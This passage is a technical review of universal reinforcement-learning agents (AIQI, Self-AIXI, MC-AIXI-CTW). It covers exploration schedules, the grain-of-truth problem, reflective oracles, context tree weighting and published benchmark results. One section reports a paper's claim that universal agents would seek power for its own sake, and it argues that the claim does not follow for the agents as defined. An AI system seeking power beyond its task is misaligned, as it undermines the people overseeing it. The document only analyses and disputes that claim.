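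As usual, the theorem puts no limit on how long this takes. A given sequence of 39 actions may have a probability of only $0.0005^{39}$, or about $2\times10^{-129}$. For the bound to apply when the agent has two actions to choose from, the error in AIQI's predictions about its own behaviour must fall below roughly $5\times10^{-130}$. The agent may do well long before that, but the proof doesn't establish this.

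AIQI also comes within $\varepsilon$ of Bayes-optimality, meaning that in the limit its value in the mixture $\xi$ is at most $\varepsilon$ below AIXI's. This is consistent with AIXI's failure to explore, because the comparison starts from the history that AIQI has produced. Under a dogmatic prior, AIQI's random actions would soon show that the threat is empty, and AIXI would also act well if it took over at that point.

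### Why exploration now has to be added by hand

AIXI values an experiment because it plans the best response to each possible result. An agent that predicts its later actions instead of planning them values an experiment only if it expects to use the result.

Take the earlier agent with a safe action worth 0.6 and an untried action that is good with probability 0.3. With a discount factor of 0.9, AIXI values the trial at 0.678 and makes it. Suppose Self-AIXI has played safe for so long that $\zeta$ predicts more safe play whatever the trial reveals. It values the trial at

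$$0.1\cdot0.3+0.9\cdot0.6=0.57$$

and keeps playing safe. If it did try the new action and got 1, it would stay with it, but it doesn't foresee that. AIQI is in much the same position. Its estimate for an action it has never tried depends only on its prior over return-predictors, and if the estimate is too low, nothing but a trial can correct it.

Choosing at random with probability $\tau$ solves this in the limit, but it is a crude way to explore because it ignores what the agent could still learn. If AIQI prefers "up" everywhere and the lock's 21-step code contains ten "downs", it has to choose all ten by chance, which takes about $10^{33}$ steps. This is still far fewer than the burst policy's $10^{889}$, because AIQI's exploration rate never falls over time.

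An agent that explores forever at a constant rate never stops taking actions it considers worse. With $\tau=0.001$ and two actions, it takes the worse-rated one about once in 2,000 steps, however sure it is that this is a mistake. If that action leads into a trap, the agent has a 99.3% chance of taking it within 10,000 steps, and once trapped, it counts as optimal. Kim and Lee suggest replacing random actions with a more sophisticated method, such as that of knowledge-seeking agents.

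### Learning from someone else's behaviour

AIXI can learn from a history that another policy produced. By Hutter's self-optimizing theorem, if any policy can learn to act optimally from that history, AIXI can too. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI has no such guarantee, even in a weaker form that allows a permanent gap of $\varepsilon$.

The smallest version of the counterexample is the game with rounds of two moves. Suppose AIQI watches a poor player who begins with "up" half the time but follows it with another "up" only one time in ten. In the record, rounds that begin with "up" give an average reward of 0.1, and rounds that begin with "down" give 0.2. AIQI therefore learns that it should begin with "down", and would earn 0.2 per round if it took over. AIXI learns the rules of the game from the same record. Two "ups" in a row give a reward of 1, so AIXI would play "up" twice.

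AIQI has learned the value of "up" for this player, and a better player would get more from the same move. Self-AIXI, as defined, would make the same mistake, because $\zeta$ would learn to predict the poor player's second move. Catt and colleagues prove a self-optimizing theorem for Self-AIXI, but they have to assume that $\zeta$ becomes nearly as good as the policies that learn successfully. They haven't yet found an interesting class of environments and policies that meets all the conditions.

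The failure lasts only while someone else chooses the actions. AIQI could have produced any finite record itself by acting randomly, so its guarantee still holds once it takes control. In the game, it would begin with "up" by chance about once in 2,000 rounds, follow it with a second "up", and eventually correct its estimate.

### A class that contains the agent

Both convergence results also assume that the agent's model class contains what the agent has to learn. For $\zeta$ to learn to predict Self-AIXI, the class $\mathcal P$ has to contain Self-AIXI's own policy. For $\psi$ to learn AIQI's returns, its class has to contain the true distribution of those returns, which depends on how AIQI acts and therefore on $\psi$. The game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied such a condition, now known as a grain of truth, in 1993 for players who learn about each other in repeated games.

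Adding the missing policy $\pi_S$ to $\mathcal P$ doesn't work. It changes $\zeta$, and therefore the estimates $Q^\zeta_\xi$, so the agent may choose differently. Its new policy may again be missing from the class. Meulemans and colleagues describe the same loop for two players who model each other, where each repair of one player's class changes the other player's best policy.

Letting $\mathcal P$ contain all computable policies doesn't help either, because no program can compute the mixture over them, and a policy that maximises with such a mixture is generally incomputable too. AIXI has this problem only when its environment contains other agents like itself, since it never has to predict its own actions. Catt and colleagues acknowledge that their results require $\pi_S\in\mathcal P$, but give no example of a class that satisfies this condition. This was Wyeth's other objection to the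 proof.

The known solution uses a reflective oracle, which Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015. An oracle is a device that answers questions a program couldn't settle by itself. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "Does machine $T$ output 1 with probability greater than $q$?", where $T$ may consult the same oracle.

The oracle avoids a paradox of self-reference because it can answer at random when the probability is exactly $q$. Suppose $T$ queries the oracle about whether $T$ will output 1 with probability greater than ½, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Any fixed answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, $T$ outputs 1 with probability exactly ½, and a random answer is permitted. For a similar reason, an agent that uses a reflective oracle may have to choose at random between actions it considers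 equally good.

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, build a class of environments from machines with such an oracle. The class is large enough to include environments containing other agents that reason about the same class. If all the agents use Thompson sampling, they converge to an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium, in which no agent could gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing its own policy. Kim and Lee obtain the same kind of result for a group of AIQI agents.

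*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) works out this construction in more detail and applies it to Self-AIXI. It constructs a self-predicting agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy, the example that Catt and colleagues had left open. An announcement of the paper, *new paper on reflective oracles and grain of truth problem*, calls it a "journal version" of the 2016 work. For AIQI, Kim and Lee use the class of all return-predictors that a machine with the oracle can estimate. AIQI is then such a machine itself, so the class contains a predictor of AIQI's returns.

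Meulemans and colleagues solved the problem for Self-AIXI at about the same time and also developed an alternative to the oracle, the "reflective universal inductor", a predictor that the programs in its own hypothesis class can consult. They merged Self-AIXI's two mixtures into one. Each of their hypotheses describes a whole universe, including the agent, so the agent's own action can count as evidence about everything else. For instance, an agent playing a prisoner's dilemma against its exact copy can take its own decision to cooperate as a sign that the copy will cooperate too.

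Wyeth argues that merging the mixtures makes less difference than it seems. When both consist of machines with a reflective oracle, separate and joint beliefs give every history the same probability up to a constant factor. An agent that starts with separate mixtures can therefore still learn that its actions and its environment are connected.

Reflective oracles show that a suitable class exists, which removes one objection to the convergence proofs, but they don't bring the agents any closer to running on a computer. A program can at best approximate the answers of some reflective oracles, and it can never be sure that an answer is final. A grain of truth also doesn't make an agent explore. For example, the agent on the island can have its own policy in $\mathcal P$, with a weight of 99%, and still never jump.

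### Does Self-AIXI have a drive to explore?

Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, argue that an existing term in Self-AIXI amounts to maximising a variational estimate of empowerment, and that Self-AIXI therefore seeks out states where it has many options. Empowerment measures how much control an agent has over what happens next, and is defined as the largest possible mutual information between the agent's next few actions and the state they lead to. If four actions reliably lead to four different rooms, the agent has 2 bits of empowerment, and if they all lead to the same room, it has none.

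The term appears in their version of the agent's rule for choosing an action:

$$\pi_S(h_{<t})=\arg\max_a\Big\{Q^\zeta_\xi(h_{<t},a)+\lambda\big[\ln\zeta(a\mid h_{<t})-\ln\pi^*(a\mid h_{<t})\big]\Big\}.$$

But the rule Catt and colleagues defined contains only the first part. Hayashi and Takahashi note that $\lambda=0$ gives the original agent, so the drive belongs to a modified agent, and the original stays on its island.

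The modified agent also has problems, because its added term contains $\pi^*$, the optimal policy the agent is supposed to find. If the agent could compute this term, it could just follow $\pi^*$.

The term also seems to have the wrong sign for its stated purpose of moving the agent towards $\pi^*$. Suppose the optimal policy takes one action with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, while $\zeta$ gives each ½. With $\lambda=1$, the rule lowers the score of the better action by 0.59 and raises the score of the worse one by 1.61. Values lie between 0 and 1, so no difference in value could offset this change, and the agent would choose the worse action. The paper's appendix gives $\lambda$ as positive in one place and negative in another.

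The link to empowerment is also weaker than the title suggests. Leaving out the sum over steps, the paper's central identity is

$$\text{variational empowerment}=\text{empowerment}-\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*,\zeta).$$

As $\zeta$ comes to resemble $\pi^*$, the last term shrinks and the left side grows, but the empowerment on the right stays the same. The agent's estimate of its control improves, but the amount of control it has does not change.

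Even a real preference for control would differ from a drive to explore. An agent in a room with eight labelled doors has 3 bits of empowerment but may have nothing left to learn. Hayashi and Takahashi also conclude that universal agents would seek power for its own sake, not only to secure reward. That might be true of an agent whose designer adds an empowerment bonus, but it doesn't follow for Self-AIXI or AIXI as defined.

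## What computable approximations show

Programs can approximate AIXI, Self-AIXI and AIQI on small problems. The best known is MC-AIXI-CTW, which Joel Veness and colleagues describe in *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009). It replaces AIXI's mixture with context tree weighting and its exact planning with Monte Carlo tree search.

### A mixture small enough to compute

MC-AIXI-CTW encodes its history as a string of bits. Each of its hypotheses is a tree that predicts the probability of the next bit from the most recent ones. One tree may use only the latest action, while another also uses the observation before it.

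Each branch ends in a counter. If $a$ zeros and $b$ ones have followed that context so far, the counter predicts a one with probability

$$\frac{b+\frac12}{a+b+1}.$$

A new counter assigns probability ½ to the next bit being 1, and seeing a single 1 raises this to ¾. A tree's prior weight halves with each extra bit needed to describe its shape, so the program gives simpler hypotheses more prior weight, as AIXI does.

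There are 458,330 trees that look back at most five bits, and each further bit roughly squares the number. Context tree weighting computes the exact average over all of them without going through them one by one. It keeps a single large tree and stores at each node $n$ the quantity

$$P_n=\tfrac12K_n+\tfrac12P_{n0}P_{n1}.$$

Here $K_n$ is the probability that a single counter at $n$ assigns to all the bits seen in that context, and $n0$ and $n1$ are the contexts that look one bit further back. The first term covers the trees that stop at $n$, and the second covers those that continue past $n$. At the maximum depth $D$, $P_n$ equals $K_n$. A new bit affects only one path through the large tree, so an update takes about $D$ operations.

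Suppose each percept is one bit that copies the action, and the agent has taken the actions 0, 1, 0, 1. A model with a single counter that ignores the action gives the four percepts a probability of 3/128. A model with a separate counter for each action gives them 18/128. If both models started with weight ½, the model with separate counters now has weight 6/7. The mixture of the two predicts that action 1 will return a 1 with probability 11/14, or about 0.79.

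The program can't learn anything that depends on events further back than $D$ bits. In its largest test, a version of Pac-Man, each step takes 26 bits and $D$ is 96, so the program can use fewer than four steps of history to make a prediction.

### From a history to an action

In Tiger, a standard test problem, one of two doors hides a tiger and the other hides gold. Opening the tiger's door costs 100 and opening the other pays 10. Listening costs 1 and gives the tiger's position correctly with probability 0.85. Suppose MC-AIXI-CTW has learned these rules, has listened once and has heard the tiger on the left. It chooses its next action as follows:

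1. It starts a search tree with the present history as the root.
2. It picks an action to imagine, favouring actions that have done well in the search so far and actions the search has seldom tried.
3. It draws a percept from its model, one bit at a time, and updates its counters as if the percept were real.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it reaches a history that the search tree doesn't contain, and adds it. From there it imagines random actions until the path is $m$ steps long.
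5. It adds up the rewards along the path and updates the average reward at every node it passed.
6. It reverses the changes to its counters, which restores its real beliefs.
7. After hundreds or thousands of such paths, it selects the action with the highest average at the root.

In step 2, the program first tries any action it hasn't yet imagined at that node. After that, it picks the action with the highest value of

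$$\frac{\hat V(ha)}{m(\beta-\alpha)}+C\sqrt{\frac{\log T(h)}{T(ha)}}.$$

$\hat V(ha)$ is the average total reward so far after action $a$, and rewards lie between $\alpha$ and $\beta$. $T$ counts visits, and $C$ sets how widely the search spreads. At a node with 100 visits, an action with 4 visits gets a bonus of about $1.07C$, and one with 60 visits gets about $0.28C$.

The search converges to exact expectimax over $m$ steps as the number of sampled paths grows, but in practice it stops long before it converges. A 4×4 grid with four actions and a horizon of 12 has about 17 million action sequences, and the program typically samples 500 paths.

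### Exploring in imagination and in the world

The bonus in the search formula produces simulated exploration, which takes computing time but loses no reward. This exploration gives the agent no evidence about the environment, because the percepts come from the agent's own model. If the model undervalues an untried action, a longer search computes the same low value more precisely.

The search can still lead the agent to run a real experiment, because step 3 updates beliefs along each imagined path. Suppose a safe action gives an average reward of 0.6 per step, and a fresh counter predicts whether an untried action will give a reward of 1 or 0. If the counters were frozen during the search, the untried action would have an expected reward of 0.5 per step and the agent would never take it. With updating, an imagined success raises the prediction to 0.75, and after an imagined failure the agent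 can go back to the safe action. Over two steps, trying the new action is still slightly worse, with an expected total reward of 1.175 against 1.2 for the safe action. Over three steps it is better, at about 1.86 against 1.8.

The search counts the value of information from an experiment only if the benefit arrives within $m$ steps. Even then, it can miss the benefit if it samples too few paths, because the later part of each path consists of random actions that make no use of what the agent has learned. The search tree has to grow past the experiment, to the decisions that depend on its result, before the average reward reflects what the information is worth.

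Veness and colleagues therefore make the agent explore by taking random actions in its environment. At step $t$, a random action replaces the chosen one with probability $\varepsilon\gamma^t$. In Pac-Man, $\varepsilon$ is 0.9999 and $\gamma$ is 0.99999, so about 90% of actions are still random after 10,000 steps and 37% after 100,000. Here $\gamma$ controls only how quickly random actions become less frequent, since the search adds up rewards without discounting.

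### The original tests

MC-AIXI-CTW first learned while taking some actions at random. Veness and colleagues then turned off the random actions and measured the average reward over 5,000 steps. The table gives the resources the program needed for near-optimal play. The share of random actions is calculated from the published schedules. The last column is for a simpler planner that tries each first action and simulates only random actions after it, with the same model and number of simulations.

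| Domain | Search horizon | Steps of learning | Random share | Simulations per decision | Reward per step | Reward with simpler planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional maze | 10 | 5,000 | 2% | 250 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 8 | 2,500 | 88% | 500 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 5 | 25,000 | 36% | 25,000 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended Tiger | 4 | 50,000 | 78% | 25,000 | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4×4 grid | 12 | 25,000 | 33% | 500 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
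| Tic-tac-toe | 9 | 500,000 | 79% | 2,500 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 4 | 10,000 | 95% | 5,000 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Kuhn poker | 2 | 5,000,000 | 0.2% | 250 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

A decision took between 0.1 and 12.6 seconds on a workstation of the time. The program matched or beat two earlier general learners, U-Tree and Active-LZ, in every domain where those learners could run. The same program learned eight different problems with no built-in knowledge of the rules, although its designers chose the memory length, search horizon and exploration schedule for each.

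The tests hardly involve planned exploration. In four of the eight domains, more than three quarters of the program's experience came from random actions. The results are evidence that the model learns well from such data and that the search uses the model well. They don't show that planning over beliefs would have led the program to collect the data by itself.

Most of the domains also need little planning. The simpler planner did about as well in every domain except Extended Tiger and, to a lesser extent, rock-paper-scissors. A short calculation explains the contrast between the two Tiger problems. In plain Tiger, the simpler planner gives no value to information because it assumes that it will act randomly later. It still listens at first because listening loses less than opening a door, which loses 45 on average at the start and 6.5 after one answer. After two answers that place the tiger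 behind the same door, opening the other door gains about 6.7 on average, so the planner opens it.

In Extended Tiger, the agent starts in a chair, hears useful answers only while seated, and has to stand up before it can open a door. The reward for gold is now 30. A planner that assumes its future actions will be random rates standing up as risky, because opening a random door then gives an average reward of −35. It earned −0.97 per step, about what it would earn by listening forever. The tree search looked four steps ahead, just enough to listen twice, stand up and open a door, and earned 3.97 per step.

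Pac-Man was a harder test, with about $10^{60}$ possible states, four ghosts and a 17×17 maze the agent couldn't see. The agent looked four steps ahead. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, and it improved with both more experience and more simulations. Its play sometimes became erratic in long corridors with no food or ghosts in sight, as one would expect from an agent that remembers fewer than four steps and has nothing to aim at within the next four. Veness and colleagues also note that it never learned to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, but the rewards they list include none for catching a ghost, so this may not have been a mistake.

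### Universal agents in a maze

*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, by John Aslanides, Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter, compares several universal agents, mainly in a 10×10 maze with one dispenser. The dispenser gave a reward of 100 with probability 0.75 at each step the agent spent on it. Walking over an empty tile carried a penalty of 1, and hitting a wall a penalty of 10. The agents saw only which neighbouring tiles were walls. They usually planned six steps ahead with 600 simulations per decision and a discount factor of 0.99. The results are averages over 50 runs.

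The agents used one of two models. With the location model, the agent knew the maze and had to find out which tile contained the dispenser. With the tile model, it also had to learn the layout, and it held separate beliefs about each tile. In *AIXIjs*, the thesis behind the software of that name, Aslanides gives the share of reachable tiles that the knowledge-seeking agents visited in 200 steps, with standard deviations:

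| Agent | Location model | Tile model |
|---|---|---|
| Information-seeking | 77.2% ± 20.6 | 98.8% ± 0.9 |
| Entropy-seeking, logarithmic score | 65.9% ± 29.6 | 72.7% ± 10.0 |
| Entropy-seeking, bounded score | 66.2% ± 27.4 | 86.9% ± 7.8 |

These results match the theory of distraction by noise. With the location model, the agents have only the dispenser's location to learn. Once they find the dispenser, the entropy-seekers stay there, because its random payouts are the only thing they can't predict. The information-seeker has nothing left to learn, so it wanders at random and happens to visit more tiles. With the tile model, the information-seeker still has something to learn elsewhere and explores almost the whole maze. The earlier noisy-tile demonstration shows the same difference between the two kinds of agent.

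The planner may account for part of the gap. Its search formula requires the largest possible score, but the logarithmic score has no upper limit, so Aslanides had to set one arbitrarily. The bounded version, which rewards improbable percepts without a logarithm, doesn't have this problem and explored more with the tile model.

Thompson sampling did poorly compared with the Bayes-optimal agent, and none of its 50 runs found the dispenser in the first 50 steps. It samples a tile, goes there and waits until the end of its planning horizon. Most of this waiting is wasted. If the dispenser gives reward with probability 0.75, one step without reward cuts the odds that it is there by a factor of 4, and two steps cut them by a factor of 16. As in the comparison with Inq, Thompson sampling also moves without direction when the sampled tile is more than six steps away.

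The gap narrowed when both agents had 100 milliseconds per decision and a horizon of ten steps, because planning with one environment takes much less computation than planning with a mixture of 100. *AIXIjs* also reports that Thompson sampling did better than Q-learning with random exploration, a standard model-free method.

Even when the Bayes-optimal agent knew the true environment and had nothing to learn, its search kept it from earning the best possible average reward. The search treats every history as new, so it spent many simulations on plans such as going left, right and left again. With very few simulations, the agent never reached the dispenser, even though it knew the dispenser's location.

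Aslanides also tested a dogmatic prior, under which the neighbouring tiles were probably traps with a penalty of 5 per step forever. The penalty for waiting in the corner was only 1 per step, so the agent waited there for the whole run, although the maze contained no traps.

Two of the reward results are hard to interpret because they conflict. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* reports that the Bayes-optimal agent earned significantly more reward with the tile model, because it had more reason to explore. *AIXIjs* reports the opposite and attributes it to the tile model's weaker prior knowledge. The only finding common to both is that the agent explored more with the tile model.

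The other puzzle is that both entropy-seekers collected more reward than the Bayes-optimal agent with the location model. They benefited because the only source of noise happened to be the only source of reward. But Aslanides expected the Bayes-optimal agent to do at least as well, and found no explanation even after giving it more than three times as many simulations. Bayes-optimality guarantees only the highest average reward over all the positions the prior allows, and every run used the same maze. The guarantee also assumes exact planning over the full horizon, whereas the agent sampled only six steps ahead.

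Experiments of this size can show that a predicted mechanism occurs, as the noisy-tile demonstration does. They can't test asymptotic optimality, because any behaviour in the first 200 steps is compatible with it. Thompson sampling has a guarantee in the limit that the Bayes-optimal agent lacks, yet it did worse here. These tests also don't establish a general ranking, because the gaps between agents changed in size with the model and the planning budget.

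### Programs that predict themselves

Catt and colleagues tested self-prediction by changing only how MC-AIXI-CTW picks actions once a simulated path leaves the search tree. The original picks them at random. Their version uses a second context tree model that has learned to predict which actions the search chooses. Unlike Self-AIXI as they define it, this agent still searches, so the experiment tests self-prediction as an aid to planning rather than a replacement for it. Veness and colleagues had already tried a similar change in preliminary experiments, and it improved play in the cheese maze.

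Each program had a single run of 10,000 steps in each of five domains, with 500 simulations per decision. The scores are average rewards over the last 2,000 steps:

| Domain | MC-AIXI-CTW | With self-prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese maze | −1.0 | 1.08 |
| Tiger | −0.29 | 0.5 |
| 4×4 grid | 0.0 | 0.24 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Kuhn poker | 1.98 | 1.93 |

Catt and colleagues count the first three as wins for self-prediction and see no significant difference in the other two. (The poker scores appear to include an added constant, since the best possible average in the original tests was 1/18 per round.)

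The unmodified program scored −1.0 in the cheese maze, where each move has a reward of −1, which suggests that it walked around without finding the cheese. In the grid it earned practically nothing. In the original tests, the same method came close to the best possible score in both environments. One difference is that the program took far fewer random actions here. The probability of a random action at step $t$ was $0.2\times0.999^t$, which gives about 200 random actions in a whole run, while the original schedule produces about 2,200 in the first 2,500 steps of the cheese maze.

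Self-prediction may have helped because imagined paths that follow learned habits reach rewards more often than random ones. With one run per domain, luck could also explain some of the difference. The experiment doesn't show that self-prediction would help as much if both programs explored enough.

*A Model-Free Universal AI* reports a similar test of AIQI. Its program, AIQI-CTW, uses context trees to predict returns instead of percepts and does no search. Kim and Lee compared it with MC-AIXI-CTW on three domains, with eight runs each:

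| Setting | Rock-paper-scissors | Kuhn poker | 4×4 grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon of both programs | 4 | 2 | 12 |
| Rounding levels for returns | 9 | 9 | 13 |
| Steps, AIQI-CTW | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Steps, MC-AIXI-CTW | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Simulations, MC-AIXI-CTW | 200 | 200 | 40 |

AIQI-CTW took almost entirely random actions at first and kept a minimum exploration rate of 1%. Kim and Lee plot reward against computing time and steps but give no table of scores. They find that AIQI-CTW has an advantage in all three domains when computing time is limited.

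This is good evidence that predicting returns takes little computation, but weaker evidence about which method learns better. MC-AIXI-CTW had a learning period of only 5,000 steps, although in the original tests it needed 25,000 steps for near-optimal play in the grid and five million in poker. In the grid, it also had 40 simulations per decision instead of 500. Kim and Lee acknowledge that MC-AIXI-CTW can reach optimal performance with far more computation. The runs also don't test their convergence theorem, which requires the recording period to be longer than the return horizon, because the two are equal in these experiments.

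### How the parts fail together

A program with a poor model can't always make up for it by searching further ahead. Veness and colleagues consider environments with fixed rules that depend only on a limited number of recent steps. For a policy that the agent follows for $b$ steps, with enough memory and a search horizon of at most $H$, they bound the total squared error of its value estimates by

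$$2H^3r_{\max}^2\,\big[\text{length of the true model}+O(\log b)\big],$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward. The largest possible return over $H$ steps is $Hr_{\max}$, so even relative to the square of that return, the bound doubles when the horizon doubles. A longer search therefore needs a more accurate model to give equally reliable values.

The bound covers only the policy the agent follows. A search also compares many plans the agent has never carried out, and if the model undervalues one of them, the error can last.

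A good model can also make a short search less useful. In the maze, the Bayes-optimal agent did worse when the dispenser always gave a reward than when it gave one with probability 0.75, although the reliable dispenser is easier to find and yields more reward. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* explains that the agent rules out tiles so quickly that planning becomes hard with a short horizon. A single visit rules out an empty tile, so the agent may soon have no candidate left within six steps. With an unreliable dispenser, nearby tiles keep some probability of holding it, so the search can still find plans that might earn a reward.

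The failures can reinforce each other. A short search gives no value to an experiment whose benefit comes later, so the agent doesn't make the experiment. Its model stays wrong about what the experiment would have revealed, and the next search uses that model. The unmodified program's runs in the cheese maze and the grid, with only about 200 random actions each, fit this pattern. More simulations would not have helped if the model had too little evidence of where the reward was.

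MC-AIXI-CTW and AIQI-CTW both rely on random actions to get out of this loop. Random actions work when a few lucky moves can reach the missing evidence, as in the 4×4 grid, where the goal is never more than six moves away. They work much less well when reaching the evidence takes a long sequence of deliberate steps, and a search of four to twelve steps can't plan such a sequence.
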